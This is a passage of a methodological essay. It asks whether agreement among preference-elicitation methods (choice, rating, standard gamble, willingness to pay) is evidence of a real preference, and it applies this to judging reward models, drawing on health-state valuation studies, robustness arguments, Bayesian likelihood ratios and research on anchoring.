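Campbell and Fiske's correlations run across people, which suits the study of how people differ but suits preferences less well. Imagine that all 200 users prefer reply A to reply B by exactly 2 points on a ten-point scale. Each user's measured gap differs from 2 only through random error, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second method is equally noisy. By either method, about 98 percent of users would appear to prefer A. But the correlation between the methods across users would be about zero, because a user with an unusually large gap in the ratings got it by chance and is no more likely than anyone else to show a large gap by the other method.

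The correction for unreliability does not help. Krajcsi (2026) points out in *Reliability and statistical power* that reliability depends on how much people really differ as well as on the noise. If people do not differ at all, reliability is zero, and the correction divides zero by zero. The table shows what happens as the users become less alike. In every row, both methods measure the same true gap, which averages 2, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.

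| Spread of true gaps (standard deviation) | Users who truly prefer A | Reliability of each method | Expected correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Almost 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The methods are equally accurate throughout, and the correlation is highest in the group where about one user in six prefers B.

Experimental psychologists know this problem. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) discuss tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the color of a word's ink. Nearly everyone is slower when the word names a different color, and one large replication project reproduced the effect in every attempt. Yet such tasks often rank people inconsistently from one session to the next. Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters favor effects that vary little between people because these are the easiest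 to detect, while a study of individual differences needs people to vary. Krajcsi separates absolute reliability, which is how much noise a measurement contains, from relative reliability, which compares that noise with the differences between people. A uniform group lowers relative reliability without adding noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues think labelers probably do have preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. But labelers should also differ least on those pairs, so a test that relies on correlations across people would do worst on the easiest cases.

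### Thirteen health states and five methods

An experiment from health economics shows how much depends on the unit. Health economists assign numbers to states of health to compare treatments for different diseases, and they have argued for decades about how to obtain those numbers. *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel, 1997) reports an experiment in which 104 students, 71 percent of them in medicine, valued the same 13 states by five methods. They attended two sessions in a lecture hall, ten days apart. Each state was described by five digits, which rated mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, in that order. A 1 means no problems, a 2 some problems and a 3 severe problems, so 11121 describes someone whose only problem is some pain or discomfort.

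| Method | What the students did | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Placed all the states on a scale from 0 (worst imaginable health) to 100 (best imaginable health) | First |
| Willingness to pay | Said how much of a monthly 700 guilders of spending money they would give up for good to escape the state and be healthy again | First |
| Standard gamble | Found the odds at which they would be indifferent between the state and a gamble on the best or the worst imaginable health | Second |
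| Time trade-off | Found how many years in the best imaginable health would be worth as much to them as ten years in the state | Second |
| Paired comparison | Said which of two states was better, once as a plain choice and once on a nine-point scale | Both |

Krabbe and colleagues converted the answers from the first four methods to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged each method's answers for each state. Across the 13 averages, every pair of methods correlated between 0.96 and 1.00. On this evidence, the four methods would seem to measure the same thing.

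They then took one health state at a time and calculated whether the students who valued it highly by one method also did so by another. For this they had 91 students. These are the results, averaged over the 13 states:

| Methods compared | Sessions | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble and time trade-off | Both in the second | 0.69 |
| Rating and willingness to pay | Both in the first | 0.25 |
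| Rating and time trade-off | Different | 0.23 |
| Rating and standard gamble | Different | 0.22 |
| Willingness to pay and time trade-off | Different | 0.18 |
| Willingness to pay and standard gamble | Different | 0.15 |

Even the low average correlations are slightly inflated. Krabbe and colleagues squared the correlations, averaged them, and took the square root, which makes negative values count as positive. With 91 students, true correlations of zero would average about 0.1 by this method.

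The standard gamble and the time trade-off are similar tasks. In both, students gave something up to escape a bad state, adjusted the amount until they were indifferent, and marked the answer by dividing a shape in two, a pie for the gamble and a bar for the years. They also did both on the same day, but sharing a session does not seem to be enough to produce agreement. Rating and willingness to pay also shared a session, and their agreement was only 0.25, about the same as rating's agreement with the methods in the other session. The similarity of the two tasks is a better explanation for their agreement of 0.69. Campbell and Fiske's standard for validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible, so the 0.69 is closer to reliability than to validity.

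The way the answers varied helps explain the gap between group averages and individuals. Differences between the health states accounted for 44.8 percent of the variation, while differences between students that held across states and methods accounted for only 4.7 percent. Almost everyone agrees that severe pain and immobility are worse than mild anxiety, and averaging over a hundred people removes most of the remaining variation. To some extent, this is the hard case again, because a widely shared preference leaves little variation between people for a correlation to detect.

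Shared preferences cannot be the whole explanation. If they were, the correlations should rise for the states on which the students differed more. Gamble values had a standard deviation of 5.3 for state 12111 (some problems with self-care and no others) and 25.3 for state 33332, which came last by every method. But the correlation between ratings and gamble values was 0.46 for 12111 and 0.17 for 33332. Much of the extra spread must have come from noise or from habits specific to the method. Such habits are clear in the willingness-to-pay answers, where some students gave up little money except for the very worst states, and others gave up almost their whole budget even for moderately bad ones.

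### Averages that hide the individual answers

In 43 of the 78 possible pairs of states, one state is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one. Having some pain is better than having the same pain and some anxiety as well. Economists say that the better state dominates, and a student who does not value it more highly has presumably made a mistake. Krabbe and colleagues counted these errors:

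| | Rating | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 pairs | 3.4% | 6.3% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| The two pairs that differ by a single step | 12.5% | 21.6% | 17.8% | 50.5% |

When the two states were only a step apart, willingness to pay failed half the time to rank the better one higher. Krabbe and colleagues seem to count ties as failures, so some of these students may have named the same sum twice. Even so, the averages were in the right order, at 86.3 on the 100-point scale for the state with pain alone and 81.1 for the state with pain and anxiety. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the method handles this pair well.

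Krabbe and colleagues dropped choice, the method closest to how developers usually train reward models, from their analysis. To save time, they had asked about only the 35 pairs in which neither state dominates. When they tried to build a single scale for all 13 states, small changes in the data moved the scale a great deal. Filling in the answers they would have expected for the other 43 pairs did not make it stable, so they rejected the results. This leaves open whether the students' individual choices matched their ratings and prices, which a researcher could have checked pair by pair without building a scale.

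Stalmeier, de Boer and colleagues (2005), in *Validity of utilities of patients with esophageal cancer*, came closer to testing agreement within a person. Fifty patients who had had surgery valued their own health and seven other states by rating and by standard gamble. Agreement was excellent for individuals as well as for the group, but the relation between the two sets of values differed strongly from patient to patient. Both findings make sense if each patient's ratings and gamble values rise and fall together, along a curve particular to that patient. Some of the variation came from patients who said they would rather die than live in some of the states. Their gamble values were 35 points lower on average than the other patients' values, but their ratings were no different. In a correlation across patients, this gap would count as disagreement between the methods, even where both methods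 put a patient's eight states in the same order.

### Why the full test failed

Krabbe and colleagues tried to run the full multitrait-multimethod test. They treated each of the 13 states as a trait, then tried grouping the states into three clusters (mild, moderate and severe), and also allowed the methods to correlate. None of the models gave a meaningful result, and the researchers concluded that the test is unsuitable for health states of this kind.

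Their reason is that the states are ordered by severity. Students' values for two states of similar severity correlated moderately. The correlations weakened as the difference in severity grew, and values for a mild state and a severe one did not correlate, a pattern known as a simplex. Discriminant validity requires traits that a researcher has grounds to call distinct, and health states of similar severity do not meet that requirement. Someone who particularly dreads pain should give low values both to pain alone and to pain with anxiety. A good method would therefore produce correlated values, and it would do worse on the test because of the correlation.

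The diagnosis is persuasive about the choice of trait. It may not rule out every part of the test, because Campbell and Fiske's last criterion asks only for the same pattern of correlations under each method, and a simplex could meet it. Krabbe and colleagues printed only the correlations for the same state under different methods, so we can't tell from their paper whether the correlation of 0.69 between the standard gamble and the time trade-off exceeds the correlations between different states.

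David Hadorn and Ron Hays ran the test successfully in 1991, in *Multitrait-multimethod analysis of health-related quality-of-life measures*. As Krabbe and colleagues describe the study, 76 people judged how much problems of varying severity in each of six aspects of health, such as physical suffering, would affect their overall quality of life. They used three methods that Hadorn and Hays had devised. The traits were people's concerns about separate aspects of health. No aspect is a more severe version of another, so the simplex did not arise.

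Anyone who studies chatbot responses faces the same choice. The correlations will probably form a simplex if the traits are how much a person values a long, a medium and a short response, but they need not if the traits are a taste for brevity and a taste for accuracy. In the second case, though, the result is about tastes, and a person with a taste for brevity may still prefer the longer of two particular responses when the shorter one is also colder or less complete.

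### Direction and strength

The health-state averages also show how methods can agree about the direction of a preference but disagree about its strength. An example is the comparison between two steps down in health, one from some pain (11121) to some pain with some anxiety (11122), and the other from 22233 to 33332, the two states with the lowest average ratings.

| | Drop for the mild step | Drop for the severe step |
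|---|---|---|
| Rating | 15.2 | 11.4 |
| Standard gamble | 4.3 | 17.1 |
| Time trade-off | 5.8 | 17.1 |
| Willingness to pay | 5.2 | 6.4 |

All four methods put the first state of each step above the second. But the mild step is larger than the severe one by rating and only a quarter as large by standard gamble. Krabbe and colleagues found that a simple curve converting average gamble values into average ratings explains 96 percent of the variation. A curve that always rises keeps the options in order but can change which gaps are larger, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends on the gaps between scores.

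People can be inconsistent about how strong their preferences are, even within one method. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* reports an experiment in which 200 people weighted the attributes of possible sites for storing nuclear waste. It measured how closely people's ordinal answers matched their numerical ones under each of four methods, and separately how closely the methods matched one another.

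Requiring agreement about strength would therefore be a much harder test, and it would fail in many cases where nobody doubts the direction, such as a preference for mild pain over mild pain plus anxiety. Procedure invariance requires only that the methods produce the same order, and a reward model misses a preference only when it gets the order wrong, so it seems right to require agreement only about direction. This does treat a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Anyone who claims that a reward model exaggerates or understates a preference would also have to show that the methods agree about strength.

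### The unit for a claim about a reward model

The claim that a reward model missed a preference is about two options and the person or group whose preference the model should track. The trait is therefore the order in which a person ranks the two options, and the methods have to agree within each person. This avoids the hard case, because if all 200 users prefer reply A, each can still show that preference by every method, and it does not matter that they are alike. It also avoids the simplex, because neighboring options do not have to be treated as separate traits.

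Reward models usually learn from the pooled judgments of many labelers, so critics will often want to make claims about a group's preferences. In *Standard gamble, time trade-off and rating scale*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) used these three methods to predict how people would rank options, then compared the predictions with people's direct rankings, both for each person and for the group. For the group comparison, they used majority vote and the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The time trade-off predicted best for both individuals and the group.

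Two methods can agree about a group but disagree about many of its members. Suppose that 60 of 100 users choose reply A over reply B, and 60 of the same 100 would pay more for A. Both methods show a majority for A, but as few as 20 users might favor A by both. A claim about a group's preference should therefore include how many members favor A by every method and how many favor B by every method.

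Agreement in order can also arise by chance. If someone's answers about two options were pure noise, four methods would still put the options in the same order one time in eight. Krabbe and colleagues' averages seem to include an example. Five of their states each involve a single mild problem, and these received very similar values. Only two of the ten pairs among these five come out in the same order under all four methods, about what chance would give. In one of those two pairs, some anxiety is rated above some pain by only 70.3 to 70.2, and the students' ratings had a standard deviation of about 12, so it would be rash to infer a preference from that order.

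For this reason, Hadorn counted one health state as preferred to another only if the difference in ratings was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, and he treated differences of less than half a point on the 0-to-10 scale as too small to matter clinically. He applied these rules to groups. For one person, the noise has to be estimated from that person's own repeated answers. Someone with no preference who chose at random between two options would pick the same one five times out of five about 6 percent of the time, and six out of six about 3 percent. So a 5 percent threshold requires at least six choices, preferably spread out and mixed with other questions so that people do not repeat an answer they remember.

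Agreement also depends on which methods are compared. If Krabbe and colleagues had used only the standard gamble and the time trade-off, they would have reported good agreement. Anyone claiming agreement should name the methods, include some that differ in kind, run them in separate sessions where possible, and report how many of the pairs involve a real trade-off. In the health-state averages, all four methods agree on 68 of the 78 pairs, but in 43 of those 68 one state dominates the other. The methods agree on 25 of the 35 pairs that require a trade-off. Hadorn's comparisons all required a trade-off between more suffering and more limits on activity, and the averages still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the ratings and a scale he built from the comparisons.

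For a given person and a stated set of methods, a convergent pair is a pair of options that every method puts in the same order, with each method's answers so one-sided that they would be unlikely if the person leaned neither way. The researcher decides in advance what counts as unlikely.

Suppose a researcher asks the user with the presentation about the two replies six times by each of four methods, with a threshold of 5 percent. The user picks the warm reply all six times and ranks it above the blunt one all six times. The ratings favor it by 3, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1 points, which is far more than noise would explain. The sums of money favor it by 2, −1, 3, 0, 1 and 1 dollars. The average is a dollar, but a person with no preference would produce an average at least this lopsided about 14 percent of the time. The pair is therefore convergent for choice, ranking and rating, but not for all four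 methods, because the sums are too noisy to count for or against the preference. More questions might settle the matter. If the sums had clearly favored the blunt reply, the methods would have disagreed, and more questions of the same kind would probably only have confirmed the disagreement.

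## The argument from agreement to existence

A convergent pair is a fact about a person's answers. The proposal treats it as evidence of a preference that the person had before anyone asked, and then uses that preference to judge a reward model. For a person and two options, x and y, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the person already prefers x to y, different elicitation methods will mostly put x first.
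2. If the person has no preference between them, methods with different biases will seldom agree.
3. The methods in use have different biases.
4. So when the methods agree on x, that is evidence that the person already preferred x.
5. What the methods agree on is what the reward model was meant to track.
6. So when the methods agree on x and the reward model scores y higher, that is evidence that the reward model has missed a preference.

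A bias here is a tendency to favor one kind of option regardless of what the person prefers. The reversal experiments support premise 3, since people's choices between bets followed the probabilities and the prices they gave followed the payoffs. Premise 1 can fail, for example, when a price question is too noisy to register a real preference, and premise 2 can fail when something like length sways every method in the same direction. The argument can survive some exceptions because it treats agreement only as evidence that a preference exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how often methods agree when there is a preference and how often they agree when there is none.

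### Robustness

Scientists often treat agreement between independent methods as evidence that something exists. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it all lead to it. To analyze robustness, a researcher compares independent processes, identifies what stays the same across them and under which conditions, and explains the cases where it doesn't. Wimsatt thinks people use robustness as a criterion of reality. For example, they take a table to be real mainly because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Wimsatt also counts Campbell and Fiske's convergent validity as a form of robustness.

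The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin pointed out that thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave consistent results. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's remark that this agreement "would be miraculous" if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

Agreement between elicitation methods about which of two chatbot replies someone prefers would be much less surprising than agreement between measurements of Avogadro's number. Those measurements could have differed by many orders of magnitude, but two replies can be ranked in only two ways, so four methods that each chose independently at random would all agree one time in eight.

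The argument from agreement to existence needs the chance that the methods would agree if there were no preference. For four methods, this is one in eight if each method's result is then like a coin flip. A formula in Wimsatt's essay gives a much smaller probability, but it presupposes a preference when applied here. If each of $m$ independent ways of reaching a result has a probability $p_0$ of failing, the probability that they all fail is $p_0^m$. For four methods that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, this is one in ten thousand, which is the chance that all four put y first when the person prefers x.

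Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns about mistakes of this general kind. There are many notions of robustness, with different justifications, and people who don't distinguish them may defend one with reasons that support another. Avogadro's number was the same before Perrin's contemporaries measured it, but a question about two replies may create the preference it is supposed to detect.

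### Four methods, with and without a preference

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{preference} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{none} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{preference})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{none})} \times \frac{P(\text{preference})}{P(\text{none})}$$

The last fraction is the odds that the person has a preference, before anyone looks at the answers. Agreement multiplies those odds by the fraction before it, the likelihood ratio.

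Suppose that four methods each put either x or y first and that, if the person has a preference, each method matches it 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. All four are then right 0.9⁴ = 65.6 percent of the time and almost never all wrong, so they agree about 66 percent of the time. If the person has no preference, suppose that each method's result is an independent coin flip, so all four agree 12.5 percent of the time. Agreement is therefore about 5 times as likely if the person has a preference as if they don't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 5.

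The coin flip represents the direction in which a method's bias pushes the answer on this pair, rather than random noise, which a researcher can reduce by asking six times. Someone with no preference might pick x six times out of six because x looks better in a side-by-side display. Asking again in the same way would not expose this, but a method with a different bias might.

A ratio of 5 is useful but not overwhelming evidence. If a user has a preference about 500 of 1,000 pairs of replies, the methods agree on about 328 of those pairs and 62 of the others, so 84 percent of the agreements reflect a preference. If the user has a preference about only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the methods agree on about 66 of those and 112 of the others, so only 37 percent of the agreements reflect a preference. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) mentions, without taking a side, that critics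 accuse "no-miracles" arguments of ignoring such base rates. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that labelers are less likely to have preferences about political neutrality than about replies of clearly different quality, then agreement about neutrality should convince us less that a preference exists.

The independence of the methods matters even more. Suppose that when the user has no preference, a shared cue determines all four results half the time. For example, one reply might be longer and look more thorough whichever method the researcher uses. The methods then agree in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125, or 56 percent, of the cases without a preference, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

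| How often a shared cue settles all four results | Agreement without a preference | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a preference after agreement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 10% of the time | 21% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 25% | 34% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 50% | 56% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 75% | 78% | 0.8 | 46% |

If the cue determines the results more than about 61 percent of the time, agreement becomes evidence against a preference, because the methods agree more often when there is no preference than when there is one.

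Adding methods does not solve this problem. Wimsatt's formula implies that more independent methods always increase reliability, and eight independent methods would raise the ratio from 5 to 55. But if a cue determines all eight results half the time, the ratio is below 1. Because each method is imperfect, all eight get a real preference right only 43 percent of the time, while the cue produces perfect agreement whenever it operates.

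These figures assume that the cue affects only people without a preference. If the cue also overrode real preferences half the time, and was as likely to favor one option as the other, the ratio would be about 1.5, but 30 percent of the agreements among people with a preference would be on the option they liked less.

### Which differences between methods matter

Wimsatt calls agreement among methods that only seem independent illusory robustness, and his main example comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists had built various mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups, not just individuals), and nearly all predicted that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade found in experiments on flour beetles that group selection could overwhelm individual selection. When he went back to twelve of the models, he found five common assumptions, all unrealistic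 and unfavorable to group selection. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all of them. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection and others were skeptical, but this difference of opinion had not made their models independent.

It is less clear what kind of difference a researcher should look for. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong standard, because some of the best cases in science do not meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion. He then tried other pollen and inorganic material, including a powdered fragment of the Sphinx, and all of it moved. These experiments were nearly identical and could all have misled him for the same reason, such as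 something about the water. But each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Other pollen ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains, and powdered stone ruled out a vital force in living matter.

On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when the favored hypothesis would explain the same result again and a rival not yet ruled out would explain a different one. Suppose the user with the presentation picks the warm reply over the blunt one in a side-by-side comparison. He may prefer it, but he may also have picked it because it was on the left, seemed especially kind next to the blunt one, or looked more thorough because it was longer. If he also rates the warm reply higher when each appears alone, position and contrast cannot explain both results. Ranking the replies in a list would add little, since it brings position and contrast back. None of the four methods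 removes the difference in length. To test whether length explains the results, the researcher needs to repeat the choice with replies of equal length, which is a small change to a method she has already used.

This fits poorly with Campbell and Fiske's advice to make methods as different as possible. Their advice makes sense for a researcher who does not know which rival explanations to worry about, but one who does can choose methods whose biases point in opposite directions, as those of choice and pricing do for a safe bet and a long shot. Suppose that, among people with no preference, each method gives the answer its bias favors 80 percent of the time. The two methods then agree only 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. If each still matches a real preference 90 percent of the time, they agree 82 percent of the time when one exists, which is about 2.6 times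 as often as when none does. Two methods with opposite biases would therefore provide better evidence than four methods that share a cue half the time.

Schupbach means his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments, and Harris (2025) examines its limits for models in *Robustness Reexamined*. Elicitation methods are more like Brown's experiments than theoretical models. The account is hard to apply to them because "no preference" covers many rival hypotheses, one for each way a person could arrive at the same answers without a preference. A researcher can rule out only the ones she has thought of.

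### What disagreement shows

Stegenga's main complaint is that robustness helps only when methods agree, and he thinks they usually do not. For example, clinicians tend to believe that influenza spreads by contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and staff seldom catch it without close contact with a patient. Other experts think it may spread through the air, citing animal studies, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded airplane. More kinds of evidence have not settled the matter, and Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases because the variety of the evidence causes the problem. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* replies that robustness still has a critical role as an aim of scientific inquiry.

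Stegenga distinguishes between inconsistent evidence, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, and incongruous evidence, where the results are in terms so different that they are hard to compare. A mark of 8 out of 10 and a price of 200 dollars are incongruous. The definition of a convergent pair removes most of that difficulty by reducing both to a ranking of two options. The evidence is still inconsistent when one option gets the higher mark and the other gets the higher price.

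When elicitation methods disagree about which of two replies someone prefers, there may be no preference to find, and the disagreement is some evidence of that. Conflicting evidence about how influenza spreads is different, because there is a fact about how it spreads whatever experts conclude.

In the model with four methods, it is fairly weak evidence. The methods disagree on 34 percent of the pairs about which the person has a preference and on 87.5 percent of the others. The ratio is 0.39, which lowers the probability of a preference from 50 percent to 28 percent. Out of 500 real preferences, the test would fail to detect 172. It also matters how the methods split:

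| Result | With a preference | No preference, independent methods | Likelihood ratio | No preference, shared cue half the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 66% | 12.5% | 5.2 | 56% | 1.2 |
| Three against one | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 25% | 1.2 |
| Two against two | 5% | 37.5% | 0.1 | 19% | 0.3 |

An even split among the four methods is strong evidence against a preference, but a three-to-one split is not. If the methods share a cue half the time, a three-to-one split is slight evidence for a preference, as strong as unanimous agreement. The cue makes all four methods agree whenever it operates, so any disagreement shows that it was not operating.

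Disagreement means even less when the methods are less accurate. If each matched a real preference only 70 percent of the time, the four would disagree on about 75 percent of real preferences, and the ratio would be 0.86. The proposal therefore reasonably uses disagreement only to stop critics from claiming a miss, not to show that the person had no preference.

### What causes the answers

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By this definition, a set of elicitation methods is valid for measuring a preference only if people have the preference and it produces their answers. Agreement among the answers seems largely irrelevant to validity in this sense, because many different causes could produce it.

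They conclude that researchers validating a test should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. For preferences, this means finding out what happens between reading two replies and naming a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain reversals in this way, and the processes they describe do not require people to have ranked the bets beforehand. An equally good explanation of why the methods agree on other pairs might not involve a prior preference either.

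Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also argue, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that the causal relation in a model of differences between people does not apply to the individual person. The brevity factor in the invented matrices might describe how 200 raters differ without describing anything in any one rater's mind. This is another reason to look for agreement within each person, although one person's consistent answers do not show what caused them either.

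None of this refutes the argument from agreement. Borsboom and colleagues' definition states what must be true for a test to be valid, and agreement can still be evidence that it is true. If four methods with opposing biases rank the same reply first, a common cause is a better explanation than luck. But a preference is only one possible common cause. Evidence about how people arrive at their answers could do more than a fifth method to distinguish a preference from the other possible causes.

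### Agreement about the wrong thing

Premise 5 says that the preference the methods detected is the one the reward model was meant to track. Even if that preference is real, agreement between the methods cannot establish this. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, raise a similar problem about questionnaires on well-being. Researchers consider such a questionnaire valid if it starts from a plausible theory, people's answers correlate with each other as expected, and the scores fit what else researchers know. Alexandrova and Haybron find this approach sound in principle. But they argue that in practice researchers neglect the theory and rely on correlations, which are too easy to find because nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else. One questionnaire might show that relationships matter more than money, another might show the opposite,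 and both could pass as valid.

One of Alexandrova and Haybron's examples is PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire. Its developers used statistics to shorten a long list of English mood words to 20. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety, which seem to matter far more to whether someone is happy. PANAS passed the standard statistical tests, but Alexandrova and Haybron propose an additional requirement, normative validity, meaning that a measure should respect what makes the thing it measures important.

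Agreement on the order of two options is less open to interpretation than a correlation, because the methods either put the same one first or they do not. But the methods can still agree about something that the developers did not want to measure. Suppose a user shows a draft speech to a chatbot and, by all four methods, prefers a flattering reply to a frank one. A reward model that scores the frank reply higher has missed a preference if the developers wanted it to predict what users enjoy reading, but it may be correct if they wanted it to reward replies that improve the speech. The result also depends on what the researcher asks, since "Which reply do you like more?" and "Which reply would help you more tomorrow?" might each produce perfect agreement across methods, but on different replies. Premise 5 is therefore plausible only if the developers have said what the reward model is for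 and the researcher has asked about that.

### What it means for a preference to exist

The argument also depends on what it means for a person to "already" prefer x. It might mean that the person has a stored value. In that case, the person compared x and y earlier, or formed an opinion of each, and answers by remembering. The woman planning a weekend away might have decided last week that she liked the cabin best.

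The claim that a preference exists might instead mean that the person has a stable disposition, a tendency to favor x when asked in many different ways, because of tastes and needs they already have. Similarly, most people have never multiplied 17 by 24, so they have no stored answer, but they will get 408 by any correct method. Or a preference might be only a pattern in the answers, so that "she prefers the cabin" just means that her answers put the cabin first.

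If a preference is only a pattern in the answers, the step from agreement to existence is trivial, because the agreement is the preference rather than evidence for it. Such a preference would also fail Borsboom and colleagues' definition, since a pattern in the answers cannot have caused them. According to Wimsatt, Campbell rejected this kind of view and thought that no measuring procedure defines the quantity it measures and that each measures it imperfectly. On the pattern view, a "miss" would mean only that the reward model's score conflicts with several other measures.

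Agreement cannot establish a stored value, because a disposition would produce the same agreement. A researcher would need further evidence, such as a record of the person stating the preference earlier without being asked. If only stored values counted as preferences, a reward model could hardly ever miss a preference, because it mostly scores responses that nobody has read before. The panicking user, for example, cannot have had a stored ranking of two replies that the chatbot had just written.

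That leaves dispositions, which agreement can support. The user may have been disposed to favor the warm reply before the chatbot wrote it, because he was already anxious and disliked being told off. The four methods are then a sample of all the ways to find out which reply he favors, including watching what he does with it. Their agreement is evidence of what the untried ways would show. Wimsatt reports that the biologist Richard Levins, from whom he took the term "robustness", saw it similarly, as sampling from a space of possible models.

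A disposition of this kind is compatible with constructed preferences. If people build particular preferences out of more basic values, as Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic think, someone's basic values may lead them to prefer the warm reply whichever method the researcher uses. The methods would then agree even though the person constructs the preference anew each time. So agreement shows that the preference did not depend much on how the researcher asked, but not that people recalled it rather than constructed it.

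On this meaning, some agreement produced by shared cues no longer counts as a false alarm. A user who favors the longer reply by every method, because it is longer, is disposed to favor it and would probably do so outside the study. Whether the reward model should track that disposition is a question for premise 5. If the cue belongs to the study instead, as when the researcher always presents the same reply first, the user may have no such disposition in ordinary use. The first question can also act as a cue, if the user makes up his mind in answering it and then stays consistent. A researcher could check for this by varying which method comes first. Suppose users who start by choosing favor the warm reply by every method, while similar users who start by naming a price favor the blunt one. Each user's answers then agree perfectly across methods, even though the user did not have that preference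 before the first question.

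## When methods agree although no such preference exists

The argument from agreement assumes that methods with different biases rarely agree about two options when a person has no preference between them. In the model with four methods, if a cue determines the answers in half of such cases, agreement provides almost no evidence of a preference. Psychologists and AI researchers have found several ways in which people's answers can agree without a preference, and each needs a different check.

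### Salient numbers

Numbers are easier to overlook as a shared cue than the length of a reply. Kahneman and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward any number they have just considered. In one demonstration, people wrote down the last four digits of their Social Security number and said whether the local phone directory listed more or fewer physicians than that number. They then estimated how many it listed, and their estimates correlated strongly with the digits.

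Stated prices can shift in the same way. In 1998 Donald Green and others asked museum visitors in San Francisco about saving 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Visitors who first considered paying $5 then offered $20.30 on average, while those who first considered $400 offered $143.12. Yes-or-no answers also shifted across the study's five questions, two about payments and three about quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood. When visitors saw no number, 4.3 percent of their answers were above the highest anchor, but 21.6 percent said "above" when asked whether the answer was above or below that anchor. The same number can therefore inflate the answers to both a yes-or-no question and an open question, making them agree that people would pay a lot.

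An anchor that raises the prices of both options equally doesn't change their order, but one that favors a particular option can make the methods agree when the user has no preference. If an interface displays "95% confident" beside one reply and "60% confident" beside the other, a user with no preference between them may still choose the first, rate it higher and offer more for it. Swapping the numbers would reveal this, because the user's choice, rating and offer would then all favor the other reply.

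### Remembered answers

A user with no preference may also pick a reply more or less at random and then stand by it. Suppose the user repeats the first answer half the time with each of three later methods and otherwise flips a coin. Each later answer then matches the first 75 percent of the time, and all four methods agree about 42 percent of the time (0.75³), compared with 12.5 percent for independent answers. If the user repeats the first answer 80 percent of the time, all four agree about 73 percent of the time.

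Unlike a shared cue, which pushes everyone toward the same reply, memory leads each user to repeat whichever reply they happened to choose first. Among many users with no preference, about half would settle on each reply, so the group's average would show no leaning even though most of its members looked consistent. A better test is to ask the same person again after enough time to forget, when a random choice should come out the other way about half the time.

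In a study by John Payne and others, 190 people valued five environmental programs in two sessions two weeks apart, saying how much they would pay in one and giving ratings in the other. Kahneman and colleagues report that the median within-person correlation was 0.51 between payments and ratings and 0.69 between different rating scales. They attribute the lower figure to noise in the dollar answers. But people filled in all the rating scales in one session, so memory may also have raised the higher figure.

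If different people use each method, memory of earlier answers can't explain why the methods agree. But the researcher can then compare only groups, and a convergent pair requires one person to answer by every method. Having the same people use each method in a separate session is a reasonable compromise, and a second set of people who each use a single method can serve as a check.

### Trained raters and leading questions

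Raters may also agree because someone has taught them what to say. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the rule a learning algorithm assumes, without changing what the people valued.

Their participants learned a simple computer game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of partial routes. One rule is to favor the route with the higher score so far. Another is to favor the route that leaves the higher possible final score. A route on which the van collects a coin while driving away from its destination may do well by the first rule and badly by the second.

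The researchers tried several ways to steer participants toward each rule. The table gives the share of choices that fit the rule, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to steer.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figures beside each route | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
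| Taught people the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule in this game, then tested people in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

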